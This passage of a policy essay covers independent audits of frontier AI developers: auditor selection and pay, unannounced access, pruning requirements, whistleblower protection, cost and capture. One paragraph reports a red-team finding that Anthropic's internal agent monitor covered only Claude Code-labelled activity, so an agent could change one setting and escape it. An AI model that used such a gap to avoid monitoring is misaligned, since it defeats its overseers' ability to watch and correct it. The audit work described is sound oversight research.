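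The second task is a simple version of a false record. The models audited in both tasks were small classifiers, so the results may not hold for the largest models. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that access alone is not enough. An auditor who has access but no definite question may learn very little.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

Developers have begun to give outsiders access on terms the developers helped set. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a METR team began receiving employee-like access in October and will publish its assessments. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the assessors good choices but objects that the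 arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

A company that chooses a strict auditor this year can still replace it with a lenient one next year. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the developer, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. These conditions would rule out the most obvious conflicts of interest, but auditors could still worry about losing future work. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research on other ways to pay auditors.

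The audit could be modelled on the Gujarat trial. Each developer would pay into a common fund, and an outside body would use it to appoint and pay the auditors. A second team would then repeat some of the work without the first team knowing which parts. There are too few qualified auditors to assign them entirely at random, but the outside body could exclude those with conflicts of interest and draw lots among the rest. Bonuses for accuracy would suit things that two teams can count, such as deployments without an evaluation, but would be harder to justify for opinions about whether a risk is acceptable.

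The small number of developers makes it difficult for an auditor to be financially independent. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the accord and earned the same from each would get about 17 percent of its fees from every client. A common fund would avoid this, since no single developer could withhold the money. Clients outside the accord would also help, but an auditor that specializes in the most advanced models may have few.

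### Access without notice

Charnock and colleagues discuss unannounced visits but warn that a developer may need time to vet the visitors, issue laptops and arrange supervision, and might have to interrupt a large training run. Shipping auditors give notice for similar practical reasons. But an AI developer can vet auditors and issue laptops months ahead, and an auditor with permission to read its records doesn't have to travel to a port, as a shipping auditor does.

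The auditor should then keep the sample secret until it is too late for the company to prepare. Employees may be able to see which files an auditor opens, so the auditor could copy the whole deployment record to a secure computer on the premises and draw the sample there. The company would know that an audit was under way, but not which 59 deployments were being checked.

Tests of live safeguards need more care. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could label evaluators' traffic so that staff can ignore the alarms it sets off. This would prevent wasted effort, but the system or the staff might then treat the test differently from a real request. The auditor could instead give a sealed list of the tests to one senior person outside the team being examined, who would open it only if an alarm led to a serious response.

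Some unannounced checks aren't worth the disruption. If the company cannot edit an old log, the dates in it will be the same next week, so the auditor can request them with the usual notice.

### Removing useless requirements

Audit findings tend to add forms that nobody later removes, so the auditor should also report which requirements appear to achieve nothing. For each report or approval, the auditor could ask who used it in the past year and what they did differently because of it. If nobody can answer, the company should consider dropping or redesigning the requirement.

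AI developers have some reason to want requirements removed. The person who led the work on Anthropic's current framework writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety efforts. That might be right, but the revision that removed them also dropped important promises. A company that wants to remove a requirement should therefore first publish its reason and the auditor's opinion, and wait until no pending decision depends on the requirement.

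A check that has never found a problem may still be useful. If staff have used it 59 times without finding one, it might still find one in every 20 or 30 future uses. That may be too rare to justify checking the spelling in a report, but it would easily justify checking whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Checks that duplicate others or come too late to affect the release are better candidates for removal.

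Simplifying how a company meets a promise is also safer than weakening the promise. The developer in the example could replace three approval forms with a system that blocks the release of any model without a completed evaluation. This would reduce paperwork and make the evaluation harder to skip. The auditor would then need to check who can override the system and how often they do.

### Protecting people who report

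Seafarers often kept quiet because they feared for their next contract. Staff at AI developers may find new jobs more easily, but they can have other reasons for silence. Homewood and colleagues cite a study in which employees who shared a reward could become dishonest as a group, and suggest that a model's release or a rise in the company's value might be such a reward. Contractors may have much the same fear as seafarers, so they should also be able to report to the auditor, even where the law protects only employees.

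Anonymity gives an employee who reports a skipped test little protection when only three people know about it. The auditor can protect the employee better by interviewing everyone in the team, asking them the same questions and keeping the notes from the company. If the logs confirm the breach, the report could then say that the auditor found it there. An employee's remark is often most useful for showing the auditor where to look, and the auditor may not need to quote it.

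Homewood and colleagues also suggest bonuses for compliance and penalties for non-compliance to make employees more candid. In shipping, targets of zero non-conformities led masters to fight findings, which is a reason to expect such incentives to make employees less candid. A developer would do better to reward people who report breaches early, including their own, and to punish concealment. It might still have to discipline someone who repeatedly released untested models, so it should not promise that people who report a breach will never be punished for it.

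### Cost, security and capture

Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 2 audit might cost $1 million or a little more, though they call this estimate very uncertain. For the smallest company covered by California's main duties, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and a continuous audit at $5 million a year would be 1 percent. Companies of that size can afford these audits, but a start-up could not, which is a good reason to limit thorough audits to developers of the most capable models.

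For audits of AI developers, experts' time is scarcer than money. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a pilot audit of how well a developer's staff understand research that AI has helped to produce. It estimates that the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the time to set up access. The auditors would spend more than 100 times as long as a typical midway audit of a cargo ship takes. If every developer needed several audits on that scale, evaluators would have to give up other useful work, such as testing new models.

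With modest effort, a narrow audit can find a hole in a developer's monitoring before an AI agent uses it. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the system covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A user or an agent could change the label, and so avoid the monitor, by changing one setting. METR thought someone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems would have been unlikely to notice this.

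Security is a more serious objection, because auditors with deep access could leak secrets or have their accounts stolen. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, but that figure doesn't show how often auditors cause them. Developers can reduce the risk by having auditors work on site with company laptops and by recording what they open. The check on evaluation dates doesn't require access to model weights or training methods.

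The security risk of giving auditors access should also be compared with the risk from access that developers already give. A dozen carefully vetted auditors would be a small addition to the 50,000 or so contractors who used Anthropic's models without the weapons filters, though some of the auditors would see more valuable secrets. Refusing auditors access also harms security if faults like the missing filters go unnoticed for longer.

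An auditor who spends years in a company's offices may come to share its views, or hope for a job there. In American banking, some senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar waiting periods for AI evaluators, and regular rotation. Both would make it harder to recruit from a small pool of experts, and each new auditor would need weeks to learn the company's systems. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that the findings be reviewed regularly by the auditor's colleagues who don't work at the developer. This review is probably the most practical protection at present, and it would be stronger if the reviewers came from a different organization and repeated some of the tests.

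An auditor's right to publish matters as much as its institutional position. Charnock and colleagues consider a clause that would let a developer block publication, as long as the public learned the audit's purpose and dates. If developers blocked every report with bad findings, the published audits would make their practice look much better than it is. Auditors should have to announce each audit at the start, so that readers can tell when a report is missing. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, and readers could do the same when a report never appears.
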